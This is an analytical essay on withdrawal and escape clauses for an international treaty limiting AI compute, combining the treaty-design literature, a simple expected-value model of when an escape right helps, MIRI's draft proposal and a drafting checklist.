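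Whether one member's departure causes an agreement to collapse may depend on who leaves and when. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* proposes that a single exit need not cause alarm, while several within a short period can hasten an organization's end. The exit of a region's leading power could deprive the others of money, leadership and legitimacy, but such a power may also threaten to leave to win reforms, and the remaining members then have a strong reason to bring it back. In an AI agreement led by the United States and China, even a single departure by either could end the agreement.

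### What the studies measured

Koremenos and Nau drew a random sample of 142 treaties for *Exit, No Exit* (2010), and Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60 percent of them had an exit clause. That is about 85 treaties, close to the 86 from which Finke took his percentile for notice periods. Human rights agreements almost always had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the treaties were between two states, so the figures may not hold for agreements with more members.

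Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tended to be longer where states had a strong incentive to cheat. Where the worry was that a government would later go back on its own promise, treaties more often made states wait longer after joining before they could withdraw. An AI agreement has both problems. A two-year waiting period, for example, would protect members during the months when they are dismantling their clusters and are most exposed, but it would also keep them in the agreement if an outsider advanced early.

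Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 percent of the agreements in another sample had withdrawal provisions and 19 percent had escape clauses. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or expiry date. She argues that details such as notice periods and approval requirements keep states from abusing their flexibility.

These counts show that governments tailor the clauses to the problem, so the clauses are probably not just boilerplate. Whether the clauses bring in members is a separate question that the counts do not settle. Negotiators probably add an exit right when they expect trouble, so treaties with one may lose more members even if the right made every member more willing to join.

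Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, addressed this difficulty for world trade by studying antidumping laws, which let a country raise tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices. After correcting for countries choosing whether to have such a law, they found that countries with one were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter tariff limits and charged lower tariffs. This is good evidence that escape clauses reassure members when each use is small and reversible. An antidumping duty on steel does not threaten a trading partner's security, and a government can lift it.

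In environmental agreements, members are mainly tempted to leave the effort to others. According to Peacock's *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), earlier theory predicted that withdrawal clauses would reduce this temptation, especially if they required long notice. In an AI agreement, long notice is less attractive when members fear that an outsider will overtake them before the notice period ends.

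Between 1950 and 1994, members of the old world trade agreement invoked its main escape clause 150 times to protect an industry against a surge of imports. They were supposed to compensate the countries they hurt or accept retaliation, but Helfer notes that both came to play only a trivial role. Governments relied more on rules describing when an exception was justified. Other countries could challenge an exception before a tribunal, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore not rely on a penalty that members have to collect from one another. An independent finding about the outsider could work better, if the agreement gives some body the authority to make one.

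Human rights treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency, provided they report it. Helfer summarizes two studies of how governments used this power. The first covered 1976 to 2007 and found that stable democracies with strong courts used it most, and that they usually reported what they had suspended and for how long. The second found that autocratic governments committed more violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights they were not allowed to suspend, but found no such increase in democracies.

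The reporting duty seems to have worked mainly because domestic courts and voters could act on the report. By analogy, a duty to explain a departure from the compute limit might restrain the United States more than China. Even that is uncertain, because the US Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether a president may end a treaty without Congress.

Widespread exit rights have not caused treaties in general to unravel. Helfer divided the exits in each five-year period by all the ratifications up to that point, and found that the rate stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over fifty years. Leaving has consequences even without formal penalties. Schmidt found that former partners later avoided new treaties with the state that left. But an average across thousands of treaties is a poor guide to whether an agreement that depends on two of its members would unravel.

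### A worked example

A small model shows how the two effects trade off. A state that stays out of the agreement gets 0. If it joins, everyone keeps to the limits and no outsider advances, it gains 10. If an outsider advances while the limits hold the state back, it loses 40. If it has an escape right and can respond, it loses only 10. With *p* as the chance that an outsider advances, joining is worth:

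- without the right: 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*
- with the right: 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*

The state joins if the result is above zero, which requires the chance of an advance to be below 20 percent without the right and below 50 percent with it. If the chance is 30 percent, the state would refuse a treaty without the right, which is worth −5 to it, but join one with the right, which is worth 4. The right gives the state the reassurance that Helfer describes.

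But the other members have the right too. Let *e* be the chance that one of them leaves without good cause when no outsider has advanced. Those who stay then lose 20 instead of gaining 10, a difference of 30. The value of joining with the right becomes

(1 − *p*)(10 − 30*e*) − 10*p*.

At a 10 percent chance of an advance, this comes to 8 − 27*e*, compared with 5 if nobody has the right. The right therefore helps only if *e* is below 3/27, or about 11 percent. Between 11 and 30 percent, the state would still join, but it would prefer a treaty without the right. Above 30 percent, the right would keep out a state that would otherwise have joined.

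The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Value without the right | Value with the right | The right helps if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 − 27*e* | 11% |
| Chance of an advance is 5% | 7.5 | 9 − 28.5*e* | 5% |
| Chance of an advance is 30% | −5, so the state stays out | 4 − 21*e* | 19% |
| A late response cuts the loss only to 25 | 5 | 6.5 − 27*e* | 6% |
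| An unjustified departure costs the others 5, not 20 | 5 | 8 − 13.5*e* | 22% |
| Responding does not reduce the loss at all | 5 | 5 − 27*e* | Never |

An escape right is most useful when an outsider's advance is fairly likely and a response would work. If the danger is remote, even a small risk of unjustified departures outweighs the benefit. The fourth row shows that a long notice period makes the right less valuable. The MIRI draft comes close to the last row, because a state that surrenders its chips during twelve months' notice can hardly respond.

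Conditions on the right to leave can help even when the people who apply them make mistakes. If each member may leave as it pleases and *e* is 20 percent, joining is worth 2.6. Suppose instead that experts must first certify the outsider's advance, that this cuts *e* to 5 percent, and that the experts wrongly reject one real advance in five. The average loss from an advance rises from 10 to 16, but joining is worth about 6, which is more than with an unconditional right to leave or with no right at all.

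The model treats *e*, the chance that another member leaves, as fixed, but members decide whether to leave partly by guessing what the others will do. In a year without an outsider advance, staying is worth 10 − 30*e*. If leaving is worth 0, a member stays as long as it thinks the chance that another will leave is below one third. If being the first to leave brings a lead worth 4, that threshold falls to 20 percent. If a member that leaves without cause instead loses chips worth 5, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A penalty therefore also reassures members that never intended to leave, because they can see that the others have more to lose by leaving.

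The example assumes that nobody would leave a treaty without an exit right. If 5 percent would leave anyway, the right helps as long as *e* is no more than about 16 percent. The example also leaves out secret violations, false alarms, differences between members, and any effect of the right on the outsider's behaviour. An outsider that expects members to match it gains less from advancing and might hold back, although the warning to Japan in 1938 had no such effect.

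The model's most important omission is harm from the response itself. It assumes that racing cuts a loss from 40 to 10. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone, the figure of 10 is wrong, and the escape right may have no value at any level of *e*.

### Stopping the outsider instead

The MIRI draft is meant to make the escape right unnecessary by reducing the chance that an outsider advances. In the example, if *e* is 5 percent, the right makes joining worth 6.65. Members could reach the same value without the right by cutting the chance of an outsider advance from 10 percent to just under 7 percent, provided that the effort did not reduce the value of joining.

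MIRI wants to begin with inducements. States that join could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial applications, and poorer members would get technical help and pay a smaller share of monitoring costs. Members would deny outsiders chips and ban imports of their AI services. The import ban would also protect members' companies, which might otherwise lose business to less careful competitors and lobby their governments to leave.

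The coalition's position is meant to improve over time. Chips break down and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink if it could not replace them. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest, while members would pay others to take up safer research. Members would use force only as a last resort.

Pressure on the outsider has a clear advantage over an escape clause because it can remove the threat, either by getting the outsider to join or by leaving it unable to build anything dangerous. A member that races in response adds a second threat to the first. Pressure would probably work against a small or medium-sized country that imports its chips and depends on trade with the United States or China.

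Restricting chips works much less well against stolen weights, because export controls that keep 100,000 chips out of a country will probably not keep out thirty. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so twenty-five of them could hold a stolen two-terabyte model, and a few more would leave room to run it. At the 2025 price MIRI cites, they would cost roughly a million dollars. A thief with so few chips could not serve millions of users or run a large research programme, but could use the model for cyberattacks.

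A capable outsider that members cannot safely coerce is a bigger problem. MIRI cites North Korea, which built nuclear weapons under severe sanctions, and Iran, whose opponents repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas destroying a data centre in Russia, or in China if it stayed out, could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI's answer is that the United States and China would both be founding members. This assumes the hardest case won't arise, and it does not help a founder that wants to know what happens if the other leaves.

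MIRI concedes that pressure may not reassure members, and that those with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop a rogue project. Leaving out the escape clause does not prevent this, and it leaves members to race without agreed limits when they most need them.

Escape rights can also weaken the pressure members put on an outsider. Stopping an outsider is expensive and dangerous, and each member would like the others to do it. A member that can train larger models whenever pressure fails has less reason to help. Drafters could require members to join the agreed sanctions before using an escape right.

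### Whether racing back is any use

The value of a right to race depends on whether a government shares MIRI's fear of superintelligence itself or mainly fears that an outsider would use it to dominate the world.

Suppose an outsider has a 30 percent chance of building superintelligence in the next few years, and a member that races in response has an independent 30 percent chance. The probability that at least one succeeds rises from 30 percent to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. For a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, the right to race has made that outcome much more likely. The government gains nothing if its own laboratory wins, because its citizens die either way, and it would not want the other members to have the right either.

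A government that fears domination weighs the odds differently because it cares who succeeds first. If it and the outsider are equally likely to be first when both succeed, the outsider's chance of being first falls modestly, from 30 to 25.5 percent, and the government gains a 25.5 percent chance of being first itself. It might also value parity, since an outsider with an equal competitor could find it harder to dictate terms.

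Most governments would probably fear both extinction and domination to some degree. For example, a government that considers extinction ten times as bad as domination, and would race only to avoid being dominated, would be worse off racing if it put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone above about 2 percent. If it values its own victory as much as it dreads the outsider's, the threshold rises to 12.5 percent. The right to race is therefore worth having only to a government that is fairly confident superintelligence can be controlled, and such a government has less reason to accept the limits.

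If nobody can stop the outsider, superintelligence is coming anyway, and a second developer affects only when it arrives, how carefully it is built and who controls it. A government that thinks humanity has some chance of surviving superintelligence would then have a stronger case for racing, though a government certain of extinction would still gain nothing by it. The dispute is therefore about both how dangerous superintelligence is and whether pressure on the outsider works.

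Finke expects governments that believe strongly in large-scale AI risk to care less about preserving their sovereignty. They would accept a tighter treaty with fewer ways out. But an escape clause has to satisfy the government least worried about AI risk among those the agreement needs, because that government can refuse to join. If that government mainly fears domination, negotiators could offer it responses that do not bring superintelligence closer, such as shared cyber defences or the use of older models that members had locked away. A limited increase in the compute limit would come after those.

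### A checklist for a complete set of clauses

1. **Who has to be in?** The entry-into-force condition should name the states without which the limits are pointless, and the text should provide for the case in which one of them later leaves.
2. **Can members see the trigger in time?** Detection, review, notice and restart together should take less time than the outsider needs. Against theft, the agreement needs security rules instead.
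3. **Who decides that the outsider has crossed the line?** Neither the member that wants to be released nor the outsider's friends should be able to settle this alone.
4. **How far do the limits move?** A good clause has a ceiling and an end date, and inspections continue throughout.
5. **What does an unjustified departure cost?** The penalty should take effect without the other members having to collect it, and it should be large enough that they can stop preparing for one another's exit.
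6. **Does the response address the fear?** A right to train larger models does not help a state that fears superintelligence itself, and a right that takes away the state's chips does not help one that fears a rival.
7. **What do members do to keep outsiders from advancing?** The plan should cover a nuclear-armed outsider, or admit that it does not.
8. **Which way out is the easiest?** A member in a hurry will choose that one. If a strict trigger requires certified evidence but anyone may withdraw on four months' notice without losing anything, the withdrawal clause decides how strong the limits are.
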